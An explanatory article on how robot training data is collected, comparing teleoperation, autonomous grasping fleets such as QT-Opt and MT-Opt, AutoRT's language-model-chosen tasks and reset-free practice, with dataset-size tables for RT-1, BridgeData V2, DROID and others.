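# Collecting real-world data for robot learning: teleoperation, robot fleets and autonomous collection

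## What robot training data is and why it has to be made

In robot learning, robots acquire skills from recorded examples or from their own practice, instead of following motions that an engineer worked out in advance. Training produces a *policy*, a program that turns what the robot senses at a given moment into its next movements. Engineers have long programmed industrial arms by hand, which works well where the parts always lie in the same place but badly in a home. In *LeRobot*, a paper describing an open-source software library for robot learning, Cadene, Aliberts and colleagues (2026) highlight one advantage of learned policies, which is that they tend to improve with more data and computing power. The supply of data therefore matters a great deal. Firms that trained language models could use text that had already been written, but recordings of robots acting hardly existed until people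 set out to make them.

### One towel, folded once

*Open-TeleVision* (2024) describes a towel-folding task for a robot that a person controls through a headset. The robot pinches two corners of the towel, lifts and folds it, moves it to the edge of the table and folds it again. The operator then makes a fixed ending pose, and the system stops recording. The record of one attempt from start to finish is called a *trajectory* or *episode*. It is also a *demonstration*, because a person is showing how to do the task. Directly controlling a robot in this way is called *teleoperation*.

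*XRoboToolkit* (2025) describes the contents of such a file for a task much like folding the towel, in which two robot arms fold a small carpet in half, fold it again and pull it aside. One demonstration lasts about 20 seconds. Fifty times a second, the system stores a picture from each of three cameras (one on each wrist, one overhead), 14 numbers for the current joint positions and 14 for the commanded positions. One demonstration therefore produces about 1,000 time steps, 3,000 pictures and 28,000 numbers. Each set of 14 has seven numbers per arm, six for joint positions and one for the gripper, as *From Pretraining to Proficiency* (2026) explains for a similar pair of arms.

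The commands in the data are hard to get any other way. In a common arrangement, the operator moves a "leader" arm and a "follower" arm copies it. *Low-Cost Mobile Bimanual Manipulation for Long-Horizon Toilet Cleaning* (2026) takes its action values from the leader's joints, so they record the position the person commanded rather than the one the robot reached. The two differ whenever the follower lags or presses against something.

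Most datasets pair the recordings with text. All 250 toilet-cleaning demonstrations share one written task description, and people labelled the stages of the job frame by frame. For *FineART* (2026), a large set of recordings of two-armed robots, one team operated the robots, a second wrote the descriptions and a third audited a sample. The file must also record details such as the type of robot and the frame rate. *Robot Learning*, a tutorial by Capuano, Pascal and colleagues (2025), includes a recording script that allows 60 seconds for each attempt and 10 for the *reset*, when someone puts the objects back for the next attempt. The reset takes up the operator's time without producing a demonstration.

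### From recordings to a policy

*Imitation learning* trains a policy to reproduce the actions in demonstrations. Its simplest form is *behaviour cloning*, which *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) explains step by step. The training program gives the model the pictures and joint positions from one moment of a recording, and the model predicts the next actions. The program then compares the prediction with what the operator did and adjusts the model to reduce the difference. If *o* is what the robot sensed and *a* is the recorded action, training looks for the policy π that makes the recorded actions most probable, by maximising the sum of log π(*a* | *o*) over every time step in the dataset. The policies in *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (Allshire, Singh and colleagues, 2026) take in three small images, 14 joint values and an instruction, and output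 the next 30 joint targets, which cover one second of movement. One of the paper's two designs is a *vision-language-action model*, which starts from a model that already handles images and text and learns to produce robot actions as well.

In *reinforcement learning*, a robot learns from its own attempts, including failures, rather than by copying recorded right answers. Each attempt receives a score, and training changes the policy to raise the expected total score, E[Σ γᵗ rₜ], where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a discount, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. In *autonomous collection*, robots gather such attempts under their own control while people only supervise. Cadene and colleagues note that imitation removes the need to design a score and reduces the risk of letting an untrained robot explore. Many projects mix the methods. In *From Pretraining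 to Proficiency*, every reinforcement-learning run starts from a policy first trained by imitation. Of the 250 toilet-cleaning demonstrations, 50 came from *interventions*, in which a policy trained on the other 200 ran the robot and a person took over to correct it.

Researchers now usually train robots in two stages, a practice that Fu (2026), in *Towards Efficient and Scalable Robot Learning*, traces to language and vision models. *Pretraining* is broad training on a large mixed dataset, and *post-training* is further training for a particular task or robot. The two stages need different data. Allshire and colleagues' pretrained policy could not fold a cardboard box at all. Ten more hours of box folding, recorded under a stricter procedure, brought it to 24%. Allshire and colleagues then used interventions for the fine adjustments the policy still got wrong.

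### What the web leaves out

The web is full of text, which is what a language model has to produce, but it contains almost none of the motor commands that a robot policy has to produce. *Robots Need More Than VLAs & World Models* (Karcini, Mehrban and colleagues, 2026) points out that a video supplies the sequence of observations o₁ … o_T but not the sequence of actions a₁ … a_T. A clip of someone folding a towel shows the cloth and the hands, but not the force of the pinch or the joint angles a robot would need to do the same. Those angles depend on the *embodiment*, the particular robot body with its joints, gripper and sensors. Robots execute commands for position, velocity or torque that are specific to one body; they do not act in pixels, as *Turning Video Models into Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) puts it.

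Software can estimate the missing actions, but *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, finds that the estimates are typically still not accurate enough for imitation learning of fine-grained tasks. Internet clips make estimation harder because the motion is uncontrolled, the cameras vary and the hand-position readings are noisy. *What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?* (2026) compares two sets of hand positions for the same videos and finds that the better set, triangulated from several cameras, helped the robot much more than the set estimated from a single camera.

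*Multi-View Latent Action Pretraining for Cross-Embodiment Robot Learning from Videos* (2026) measures how much performance drops when action labels are scarce. Policies trained with only a handful of action-labelled demonstrations per task succeeded 42.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for policies trained with all the action labels. Adding video of other robots, without actions, raised success by about 6 points in the single-camera setting, much less than the 32 points lost without the full labels.

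The strongest results in robot learning still rest on recordings that include robot actions, according to a survey of the field by Karcini and colleagues. They argue that the world already contains plenty of physical behaviour, but robotics lacks the tools to turn it into commands. If they are right, good enough tools would make much purpose-built collection unnecessary, but for now people still have to make the recordings. Fu puts the largest open robot datasets at less than a hundred-thousandth the size of the text and image collections behind leading models, and says each further hour of recording requires a robot, an operator, a place to work and a real-time control interface.

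### Trajectories, robot-hours and human-hours

People report the size of robot datasets in different units, and the choice of unit can reverse a ranking. The figures for QT-Opt, a set of robot grasping attempts, and DROID, a set of teleoperated demonstrations, come from *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation*, a survey by Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026). ABC-130K is the dataset of Allshire and colleagues. For the recordings described in *YUBI* (Ohkawa, Arima and colleagues, 2026), people did the tasks with a light gripper in each hand, without a robot. The values in the last column were calculated by division.

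| Dataset | Kind of hour | Trajectories | Hours | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QT-Opt | robot, autonomous | 580,000 | 800 | 5 s |
| DROID | robot, teleoperated | 76,000 | 350 | 17 s |
| ABC-130K | robot, teleoperated | 134,806 | 3,553 | 95 s |
| FineART | robot, teleoperated | 40,543 | 1,718 | 153 s |
| YUBI | human, handheld gripper | 5,560,000 | 54,560 | 35 s |

QT-Opt has 14 times as many trajectories as FineART but less than half as many hours of data. Frame counts can also mislead. FineART's 185.5 million frames are time steps, and because it uses four cameras, it has four times that many images. *RoboCap Origami 500*, a set of paper-folding recordings from people wearing cameras, lists 51.1 "stream-hours" of video for 6.5 hours of folding because eight cameras filmed at once.

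Hours are the best common measure of robot training data, provided that two kinds are counted separately. A *robot-hour* is one hour of recorded operation by one robot, and it contains commands that this robot carried out. A *human-hour* is one hour of human activity recorded with a handheld gripper, a glove or a head-mounted camera. Human-hours cost less but must be translated into robot movements. Ohkawa and colleagues had to convert gripper positions into joint angles for each type of robot, and they played the movements back more slowly because the people had moved faster than the arms safely could. One human-hour may therefore contain more completed tasks than a robot-hour and still be less useful for training a given robot. There is no fixed conversion rate between the two, so a total that combines them has no clear meaning.

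### How many hours a year

The output of any collection effort follows from four factors:

useful hours per year = machines × recording hours per day × working days × share of recordings fit for training

If a centre has 100 stations that each record 6 hours a day, 300 days a year, and it keeps half of what it records, it produces 100 × 6 × 300 × 0.5 = 90,000 useful hours a year. The same 100 stations could produce at most 876,000 hours, a little under ten times as much, if they ran day and night all year and all the data were usable. Growth beyond that requires more machines and people to run them. The *collection ceiling* is the limit that robots, people, working hours and variety of settings together place on the amount of useful physical data collected per year.

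In the YUBI project, Ohkawa and colleagues ran 44 desks around the clock for over six months, with 363 operators. Six months at that rate is roughly 192,000 desk-hours, but the dataset holds 54,560 hours, or 28% of that. Each desk therefore yielded under seven hours of data a day on average. Resets, shift changes and discarded attempts presumably account for much of the remaining time.

The share of data fit for training is the least certain factor. As Potter understands it, only a fraction of teleoperation data proves useful, but Ye and colleagues ran automatic checks over 10,208 hours of published recordings and kept 10,072 of them, nearly 99%. Both can be right, because the checks looked for technical faults, such as sudden jumps or contradictory joint readings, in datasets whose makers had already chosen what to release. A recording can pass every check and still add nothing that earlier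 recordings lack. The 0.5 in the example is an illustrative round figure, and using 0.25 instead would halve the answer.

### Why hours are not enough

The carpet-folding policy shows how little data a narrow skill can require. It started from a pretrained model, trained on 100 demonstrations totaling about 33 minutes, and then folded the carpet for half an hour without a failure. This result doesn't show whether it could fold shirts, or work on another table under different light. Cadene and colleagues report that a popular small policy can learn one task from as few as 50 trajectories, but needs retraining whenever the conditions change.

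Recording more hours is meant to add breadth, but it does so only if the recordings differ. Ye and colleagues warn that extra data may help little when trajectories are repetitive. All 580,000 attempts in QT-Opt belong to a single task, while ABC-130K covers 195 tasks with far fewer episodes. Sample recordings in *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections* (2026) show five types of garment in four households, a kind of variety that more hours at one laboratory bench would not provide. Fu points out that demonstrations cover only the situations operators choose to visit, so even a varied programme has gaps.

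Allshire and colleagues found that different operators do the same job in different ways, which makes the data harder to learn from, so they adopted a stricter procedure for box folding. It seems useful to collect data on many objects in many places, with a fairly consistent way of handling them. The four-factor formula accounts for neither variety nor consistency, so an estimate of hours should include a count of tasks, objects and places.

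### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Laboratory studies describe their methods in detail and can show that a way of collecting data works, or that one policy beats another under the same conditions, but their samples tend to be small. Ohkawa and colleagues tested a parts-sorting task with and without 8,434 hours of pretraining on their recordings. Success rose from 2 of 20 attempts (95% confidence interval 3% to 30%) to 13 of 20 (43% to 82%). The intervals do not overlap, so the pretraining almost certainly helped, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

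Anyone can check the size and contents of a published dataset, but the dataset alone is weak evidence of how useful it is. Companies run many of the largest collection efforts and often keep the data private, so outsiders mostly have to take their totals on trust. Commercial deployments show whether a policy can handle ordinary customers and mess, but only at sites the company chose. Measuring the effect of more data requires experiments that vary the amount of data and hold everything else fixed. The formulas fitted to the results, known as scaling laws, are reliable only near the range tested. Projections of future supply extend those formulas and current growth rates, so they share all the weaknesses of both. Trials in which AI agents run robot experiments show what the agents can do with the equipment and tasks they were given. Theoretical arguments can identify which limit would be reached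 first under stated assumptions, but they cannot establish the number of robots.

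## Laboratory robots that practise on their own

Teleoperation needs at least one person per robot. From 2015, several laboratories tried to avoid this by leaving robot arms to practise alone, nearly always at picking up objects. This worked very well for grasping but much less well for other skills, for reasons that still limit autonomous collection.

### The arm farms

Pinto and Gupta (2015), in *Supersizing Self-supervision*, used one two-armed Baxter robot at Carnegie Mellon University. People switched it on and scattered objects over a table, and it then ran for 8 to 10 hours a day. Each attempt went as follows:

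1. Software compared the camera image with the empty background and chose a region that had something in it.
2. An arm moved to 25 cm above that region and picked a random point and a random gripper angle.
3. The arm went down, closed the gripper and lifted it by 20 cm.
4. A force sensor in the gripper registered whether it was holding anything, and the program stored the images and the arm's path with the label "success" or "failure".

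Only 8% of these random grasps succeeded, but the failures were useful because a network also has to learn where not to grasp. Pinto and Gupta trained a network to predict which of 18 gripper angles would work at a given spot. When the network then chose the next grasps, 38% succeeded. Training on about 2,000 of these chosen grasps improved its predictions by more than training on 20,000 random ones had. After 50,567 attempts over 700 hours, the robot could pick up 66% of objects it had not handled before.

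At Google, Levine, Pastor and colleagues ran between 6 and 14 robot arms for two months and recorded about 800,000 grasp attempts (*Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping*, 2016). The robots detected successful grasps in two ways. If the fingers stopped more than 1 cm apart, they were holding something. This test missed thin objects, so the robot also photographed the bin, dropped whatever it held and took another photograph. If the two pictures differed, it had picked something up. People only had to turn on the system and swap the objects in the bins.

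Two later Google projects kept the bins but changed the learning method. In *QT-Opt*, Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018) used seven arms and achieved a 96% success rate at grasping unfamiliar objects. In *MT-Opt*, Kalashnikov, Varley and colleagues (2021) extended the work to twelve tasks, such as lifting a particular plastic food out of a pile or placing an object on a chosen section of a plate.

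| Project | Robots | Attempts | Collection period | Success after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinto and Gupta | 1 (two arms) | 50,567 | 700 hours | 66%, new objects |
| Levine and colleagues | 6–14 | about 800,000 | 2 months | 80%, new objects |
| Kalashnikov and colleagues, QT-Opt | 7 | 580,000 | 4 months | 96%, new objects |
| Kalashnikov and colleagues, MT-Opt | 7 | nearly 800,000 | 16 months | 58%, average of 12 tasks |

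The test objects and grippers differed, so the last column allows only a rough comparison. When the QT-Opt team ran the 2016 method on its own test objects, that method scored 78% and QT-Opt scored 96%. The older method had more grasps to learn from, so the gain came largely from the learning method.

More data also helped. When Levine and colleagues had their robot empty a bin of new objects, its failure rate was 47.5% after training on roughly the first eighth of the data, 25% after training on half and 17.5% after training on all of it. These figures overstate the effect of quantity, because the later attempts in the data also came from better policies and contained more steps.

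### How QT-Opt learns from a pass or a fail

A grasp attempt in QT-Opt can take up to 20 steps, and the robot checks only at the end whether the grasp succeeded. The reward is 1 for a successful grasp and 0 for a failed one, with a penalty of 0.05 for each step before the end to encourage quicker grasps. The learning method therefore has to estimate which earlier movements contributed to success.

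*Q-learning* does this by estimating Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. For every recorded step, the program computes a target value:

target = r(s, a) + γ V(s′)

V(s′) = min { Q₁(s′, a\*), Q₂(s′, a\*) }, where a\* is the action for which Q₁(s′, a) is highest

Here r is the reward at that step, s′ is the situation that followed, and γ is 0.9. Q₁ and Q₂ are two older copies of the network. Training adjusts the current network to move its estimate Q(s, a) closer to the target. Q-learning tends to overestimate, and using the lower of two estimates counteracts this. In one comparison on the real robots, taking the lower estimate raised success from 63% to 81%.

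Suppose the last action of an attempt completes a successful grasp, so its value is 1. The action before it gets a target of −0.05 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.85, and the action before that gets −0.05 + 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.715. Earlier movements that made the grasp possible therefore receive credit too. Without being programmed to do so, the trained policy knocked over a ketchup bottle to make it easier to pick up, and broke apart a block puzzle that was too wide for the gripper.

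The robot also has to find the action with the highest Q. An action in QT-Opt combines a movement in three dimensions, a rotation, a command to open or close the gripper and a choice whether to stop, so there are infinitely many to compare. The program draws 64 candidate actions at random and scores each one with the network. It keeps the best 6, fits a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) to them, and draws 64 new candidates from that curve. Two rounds of sampling and scoring are enough to choose each action.

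Because Q-learning can use attempts made by any policy, Kalashnikov and colleagues could reuse everything their arms had recorded over four months. Training only on the 580,000 stored grasp attempts gave a success rate of 87%. Adding 28,000 attempts made by the newest policy while it was still learning raised the rate to 96%. These attempts included the current policy's own mistakes, which the older data could not contain.

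In a simulated experiment in the same paper, training on 300,000 steps from a scripted routine gave 20% success, and training on the same number from a half-trained policy gave 37%. Using half from each source raised it to 86%, though both sources had succeeded equally often while collecting the data. The script made nearly the same movements every time, so the network had little to compare them with.

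### Why other tasks were harder

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, concludes that autonomous collection scales only when outcome labels and resets are reliable. Both are easy in grasping. A finger sensor or a pair of photographs shows whether the robot picked something up, and dropping the object back into the bin sets up the next attempt. *Physical AI* contrasts this with washing a cup, where there is no simple way to check the result or to make the cup dirty again.

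Even the simple checks are sometimes wrong. Of 28 grasps by the best QT-Opt policy that were recorded as failures, 3 had succeeded, but the photographs had missed a small object. For the twelve tasks in MT-Opt, Kalashnikov and colleagues trained a separate network to classify attempts as successes or failures from the final camera images. It needed about 5,000 labelled images per task, and people kept adding labels as the robots reached states that the network misclassified. On images from a robot left out of training, it missed 0 to 10% of true successes, depending on the task, and wrongly passed at most 2% of failures. The robots practised automatically, but each new task began with a good deal of human labelling.

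To reset the scene between attempts, the MT-Opt team built a pair of bins joined by a motorised hinge. The mechanism could shuffle the contents and tip them back into the first bin at any hour. This works very well for plastic food, but a similar mechanism probably could not unfold a shirt or refill a glass.

The remaining obstacle is that a robot learns from reward only if it sometimes receives some. Pinto and Gupta's "random" grasps varied only in place and angle, and the arm always lowered, closed its gripper and lifted in the same sequence. When the QT-Opt team tried random movements throughout, the arms succeeded too rarely to learn anything. The team instead began with a script that succeeded 15–30% of the time, then switched to the learned policy once its success rate reached 50%.

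Longer tasks make this much worse. Suppose each stage of a task succeeds by luck 8% of the time, like the random grasps of 2015. A three-stage task then succeeds about once in 2,000 attempts, and a four-stage task about once in 24,000. MT-Opt needed 25 seconds per attempt, including the reset. At that rate, one robot would take about 14 hours to get one success on the three-stage task and about a week on the four-stage task.

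MT-Opt avoided some of this by using easy tasks to collect data for harder ones. A robot told to lift anything will sometimes lift the plastic sausage, and the program can relabel that attempt as a success at lifting the sausage and use attempts that lifted something else as examples of failure. A policy trained on all the sausage successes, but only on failures from the sausage task itself, succeeded 3% of the time. Adding the relabelled failures from other tasks raised this to 39%.

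Success rates still varied widely between tasks. The robots succeeded 89% of the time at lifting any object, after 635,000 attempts, and 29% of the time at lifting a particular box, after 6,000. They learned new skills quickly if these resembled old ones. For example, they could cover an object with a cloth 44% of the time after 3,000 attempts, and 79% of the time after 6,000 more.

### AutoRT: robots that choose their own tasks

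The arm farms repeated a few tasks in one place. In *AutoRT*, Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues (2024) sent one-armed wheeled robots around four Google office buildings and used AI models to choose what each robot should try. Over seven months, 53 robots recorded about 77,000 attempts, with up to just over 20 running at once.

A robot first drove to a spot where its map showed objects. A vision-language model, which takes in images and produces text, described the scene and named five objects. A language model then proposed tasks, following a list of rules that Ahn and colleagues call a robot constitution. The rules forbade tasks that involved people, animals, sharp objects, electrical equipment or anything heavier than a book, and tasks that needed two arms. Another call to a language model checked each proposal against the rules and either rejected it or assigned it one of three methods of execution.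 The program picked one of the remaining tasks at random. After the attempt, the robot could drive to another scene instead of waiting for someone to tidy up, which reduced manual resets.

The rules helped but did not catch everything. In a sample of 259 proposed tasks, 31 were unsafe or impossible, and the filter caught 17. The other 14 were all meant for human operators, who turned them down. Ahn and colleagues also required a person to keep the robots in sight unless the area was fenced off. One person watched three to five of the wheeled robots, or up to eight stationary ones.

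| Method | Attempts | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted picking | 73,293 | 21% |
| Teleoperation | 3,060 | 82% |
| RT-2, a learned policy | 936 | 4.7% |

RT-2, a vision-language-action model that Google had trained on earlier robot data, did so badly in these offices that Ahn and colleagues used it less and less. They attribute its poor performance to surroundings and objects very unlike those in its training data, and to the robots' need to drive around.

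The recordings cover more than 6,650 different instructions and, by a measure based on image features, were more visually diverse than the dataset used to train RT-1, an earlier Google policy. The wording of the instructions was also more diverse, but by a smaller margin. The average distance between instructions was 1.10 to 1.14, depending on the model that described the scene, compared with 1.07 for RT-1's dataset, on a scale where 1.41 is ideal. The movements varied far less than either measure suggests, because 95% of the attempts came from one script that reached down, closed the gripper and lifted.

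Training RT-1 on the data improved it modestly. Its successes rose from 0 to 3 in 24 attempts at picking things up from different heights, and from 1 to 3 in 10 attempts at wiping, but differences this small could easily be luck. Ahn and colleagues treated the training as a basic check on the data, and they suggest that the data is hard to learn from because it covers so many different scenes with few examples of each.

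### Practice without resets, 2025 and 2026

General-purpose AI models have since taken over much of the checking. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Find Something You Can't Do*, show a model photographs from before and after an attempt and ask whether the task succeeded. The best of the five models they tried, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, matched human judgments on all 100 test pairs. The robot needed no human labels while it practised, whereas MT-Opt had needed thousands of labelled images for each task. The results of these tasks are easy to see in a picture, such as whether a drawer is open, so the check might be less accurate for results that are harder to see, such as whether a cup is clean.

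Resets have proved more stubborn. Fang and colleagues argue that a robot able to restore any scene would already have much of the skill it is supposed to be learning. Their system, FIND, therefore leaves the scene as it is and looks for something else to practise. They chose eight tasks in four reversible pairs, such as opening and closing a drawer or hanging up a mug and taking it down. After each attempt the model lists which tasks are now possible, and the program chooses among them with weights

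w = max(ε, 1 − p)

where p is the success rate over the last 20 attempts at that task and ε is a small minimum that keeps every task in rotation. A task that succeeds 40% of the time gets six times the weight of one that succeeds 90% of the time.

Average success rose from 55% to 71.9% over five separate training runs, each tested with 20 attempts per task. In one six-hour run, the robot made 456 attempts and needed human help 30 times, mostly because it had dropped an object in an awkward position. The longest stretch without help was 48 minutes. The robot also started with a good deal of human help, since Fang and colleagues had adapted an existing vision-language-action model using 50 teleoperated demonstrations of each task.

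Other groups have the robot put things back. *RoboClaw* (2026) trains two policies for each task, one to do it and one to undo it. *RADAR* (2026) plans the task and its undoing together, with the undoing steps in reverse order. If the restoration fails, the robot starts its next attempt from the scene as it is. *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (2025) reports 100% success on two real tasks within two hours of training. It also describes a loop of four stages for handling a computer graphics card, each leaving the card where the next one needs it. After at most eight hours of training per stage, the robot ran the loop for at least an hour without help.

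These results are much better than those the arm farms got on anything except grasping, but they cover only a handful of tasks, which people chose because the end of one attempt can serve as the start of another. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not extend to tasks without that property. Cooking is one example.

Robots can collect data without a success check if the data is used to train something other than a policy. *PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026) collects data for a *world model*, which predicts the video that would follow from a given action. A fumbled grasp is as informative for this as a good one. A vision-language model generates instructions and a robot policy attempts them. When an object drifts towards the edge of the robot's reach, the model generates an instruction to bring it back. The system ran for up to eight hours without anyone present, including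 overnight. A world model trained on six hours of this data predicted all six types of event tested, including slips, collisions and missed grasps, more accurately than one trained on six hours of human demonstrations. Further training inside the world model improved policies' success on the real robot by up to 65%.

### Robot-hours per supervisor

A teleoperator produces at most one robot-hour per hour of work, whereas a person working with AutoRT produced three to five. In *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (2025), one person looked after three or four robots practising with blocks on a table, for about 20 hours per experiment. That person gave no labels and stepped in only when a block fell off the table or the blocks at a station had not been shuffled for three to five minutes. FIND needed a person every 12 minutes on average. If each intervention took a minute, its robot would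 need help 8% of the time, and one person could probably look after several.

These ratios overstate the advantage of autonomous collection if the goal is to collect successful examples. One AutoRT supervisor with four robots running the picking script, which succeeds 21% of the time, collects about 0.84 successes in the time of one attempt. A teleoperator with a single robot collects 0.82, if attempts take equally long, and those successes include far more difficult movements. Supervising four robots in this way therefore adds very little for imitation learning, but it adds more for reinforcement learning and world models, which can also use the failures.

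Unattended robots also stand idle much of the time. The seven MT-Opt arms could make about 23,000 attempts a day, enough to collect the whole dataset in about five weeks of continuous work, but collection took 16 months. The pandemic and a change of laboratory explain part of the gap. In the four-factor formula, removing the operator raises the possible recording hours per day, but the hours actually recorded still depend on working hardware and on people to maintain it.

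Most of these robots practised in a narrow range of settings. Levine and colleagues expected their policy to fail on shelves, because all 800,000 of its grasps had been on a flat surface. FIND's robot practised with two cubes, a bowl, a drawer, a mug and a mug stand. AutoRT's settings were the most varied, but staff still scattered and swapped objects every day from a stock of more than 100, since the robots could only propose tasks with what they saw. A robot doing useful work for customers would meet new objects without such help, but it would first have to be competent enough to do that work. RT-2 was far from that level in unfamiliar offices, with a success rate of 4.7%, and most systems that practise successfully in 2026 start from policies that people have taught by demonstration.

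## Teleoperation: how demonstrations are recorded and what datasets it has built

Teleoperation requires an operator for every robot, but it can record tasks that can't be scripted, such as pulling a credit card out of a wallet. The operator's control device affects both what data is recorded and how well the robot moves.

### Controllers, leader arms and exoskeletons

A *virtual-reality (VR) controller* is a handset that a headset tracks in space. The robot's gripper follows the handset and software calculates the joint angles, so the same handset can control many kinds of arm. Ye and colleagues note that this indirect control can add delay and reduce precision, especially when the operator has to coordinate many joints or press against something.

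Leader arms, which a follower robot copies joint by joint, give more direct control and make it easier to coordinate two arms. ALOHA is a well-known two-armed example. The leader in GELLO, a cheaper design, is a scaled-down replica of the robot's arm that has the same joint layout and is made from 3D-printed parts and inexpensive actuators. But a robot with different joints usually needs a different leader.

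An *exoskeleton* is a frame that the operator wears on the arms. Sensors measure the angles of the operator's joints, and the robot's joints bend to match. If the human and robot joints do not correspond, software has to convert the angles first. For Dexora, a dataset from a two-armed robot with fingered hands, operators controlled the arms through an exoskeleton and the hands through VR.

### From the operator's hand to the stored action

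*Bridge Data* (2021), which presents 7,200 demonstrations recorded mostly around toy kitchens and sinks, describes a simple VR system. Its successor, by Walke, Black and colleagues (2023), in *BridgeData V2*, also used a VR controller and a small, cheap arm. Together they show how a hand movement becomes data:

1. The headset lies on the table next to the robot and tracks the handset in the operator's hand.
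2. Software applies the handset's motion to the gripper. If the hand moves 10 cm to the left in one second, and the scale is one to one, the gripper's target also moves 10 cm to the left.
3. *Inverse kinematics*, a calculation that finds joint angles for a desired gripper position and rotation, converts the target into angles for the arm's six joints.
4. The motors move the arm while the cameras record.
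5. Five times a second, the system stores the pictures and an action.

The action in BridgeData V2 has seven numbers:

a = (Δx, Δy, Δz, Δroll, Δpitch, Δyaw, g)

The first six are the changes in the gripper's position and rotation, and g opens or closes it. The one-second movement to the left becomes five actions of about 2 cm each. The file doesn't need to include the operator's elbow or shoulder motion, because the robot only has to reproduce the gripper's path.

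*DROID* (Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024) recorded commands 15 times a second as both joint values and gripper positions, so later users can choose between them. The robots in *RT-1* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2022) had wheels, and a joystick on the remote set how far the base drove and turned. For training, *RT-1* rounded each arm and base value to one of 256 evenly spaced levels. For a value that could range from −10 to +10 cm, each level would be about 0.8 mm wide.

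While a policy controls the follower arm, the leader arm stays where the operator left it. If a person then took over and the follower copied the leader's joint angles, the follower would jump. Allshire and colleagues solve this by measuring how far the leader's hand has moved since the takeover and applying the same change to the follower's gripper, using inverse kinematics to find the joint angles. The operator starts the takeover with a button or a foot pedal, and the leader needs no extra motors.

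### Touch, speed and fluency

With a VR handset or a passive leader arm, the operator cannot feel the gripper hit a table. Active leader arms can provide this feedback, but they need more complicated setup and control software, according to Allshire and colleagues. Ye and colleagues favour having the operator steer the robot itself by a handle and feel the contact directly. The operator's hand may then appear in the training images, although it will be absent when the policy runs.

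The recordings often leave out touch as well. DROID's files contain images, positions and velocities, but no contact forces. A policy trained on them has to infer from the images and the robot's motion whether a plug is jammed or a grip is slipping.

Teleoperated robots also move slowly. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) describes a policy trained on both robot data and recordings of human hands. The Qwen team had to slow three sets of hand recordings by factors of about 1.7, 2.2 and 4 to match the speed of the robot data. The people and tasks differed between the sets, so these factors are only a rough guide to how much teleoperation slows someone down.

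Long pauses seem to explain little of this slowness. *MolmoAct2* (2026), a paper on another robot model, cut idle stretches out of DROID and kept 17.76 million time steps. At 15 steps a second, that is about 329 hours, 6% less than the original 350, and the edited version also has 2% fewer episodes. Operators appear to be moving for most of the recording, but more slowly than they would with their own hands.

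An operator's skill makes a large difference to the speed and quality of demonstrations. In the shirt-folding recordings of Allshire and colleagues, one operator averaged 59 seconds per episode and another 205, and the slower operator's folds were worse. Operators also improve with practice, so for one experiment the team used only the later half of each person's recordings.

### Five datasets, 2022 to 2026

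The best-known teleoperated datasets have grown from tens of thousands of short episodes to thousands of hours. Ye and colleagues provide the figures for AgiBot World, a Chinese dataset from 2025, but list no hours for RT-1. Allshire and colleagues, whose own dataset is ABC-130K, estimate that BridgeData V2 contains 100 hours.

| Dataset | Robot | Trajectories | Hours | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
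| RT-1 (2022) | one arm on wheels | about 130,000 | – | 744 instructions |
| BridgeData V2 (2023) | one small arm | 60,096 | about 100 | 13 skills, 24 environments |
| DROID (2024) | one arm on a movable desk | 76,000 | 350 | 86 verbs, 564 scenes |
| AgiBot World Beta (2025) | two arms | 1 million | 2,976 | 217 tasks |
| ABC-130K (2026) | two arms | 134,806 | 3,553 | 195 tasks |

For **RT-1**, Brohan and colleagues collected demonstrations with 13 robots over 17 months, mainly in "robot classrooms", sections of kitchen counter modelled on a real office kitchen. Each robot drove itself to a station, where software gave the operator an instruction to demonstrate and directions for rearranging the scene. In more than 3,000 real-world trials, the resulting policy succeeded on 97% of familiar instructions and 76% of new ones that combined familiar actions and objects. Its success rate was 83%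 with distracting objects nearby and 59% against unfamiliar backgrounds.

Brohan and colleagues also retrained the policy on parts of the data. Capping the number of examples per instruction left 51% of the recordings and reduced average success in the three unfamiliar conditions from 73% to 50%. Removing the quarter of instructions with the fewest examples left 97% of the recordings but lowered success there nearly as much, to 54%. The gap was larger on familiar instructions, where success fell to 71% with the cap and 86% with the instructions removed.

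To build **BridgeData V2**, Walke and colleagues spent about $4,000 on each robot setup. To save time, operators did not put objects back between attempts or label what they had done. Crowd workers wrote the descriptions later. Every 50 trajectories, the operator swapped the objects and moved the cameras and the workspace. The dataset includes 9,731 attempts by a scripted picking routine, which often failed but needed no operator.

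Walke and colleagues trained six existing learning methods on the data and tested each policy on tasks such as stacking a block or sweeping beans, with ten attempts per task. Performance improved with more data and larger models. Some skills also worked at another institution, which matters for a shared dataset because few laboratories can copy the original scenes exactly.

For **DROID**, Khazatsky and colleagues built 18 copies of the same robot setup. Over 12 months, 50 people at 13 institutions in North America, Europe and Asia used them in 52 buildings. Each copy's arm, cameras and computers stood on a wheeled desk with a single power cable. In each new scene, the operator listed possible tasks and the software picked one at random for each attempt, which stopped people from repeating the easy ones. The software also occasionally suggested changing the lighting, the objects or the camera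 positions. After about 20 minutes of recording, the operator moved to another scene.

To test DROID, the team collected 50 to 150 new demonstrations of each of six tasks, including making toast and cooking lentils. They trained one policy on these demonstrations alone, a second on an equal mix of these and DROID, and a third on an equal mix of these and Open X-Embodiment, which pools recordings from many laboratories. Each policy had ten attempts per task and condition. The policy trained with DROID beat the next best policy's success rate by 22 percentage points in familiar conditions and by 17 when the researchers added or changed objects. All three policies failed when the researchers put extra objects inside a drawer the robot had to use.

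**AgiBot World** is far larger than the earlier three datasets, and Allshire and colleagues say it emphasises long tasks. It comes from a two-armed robot that costs about $30,000. The Qwen team used only the recordings made with grippers, about 2,400 hours. The dataset's million trajectories average less than 11 seconds, which is short for long tasks, so some may be segments of longer recordings.

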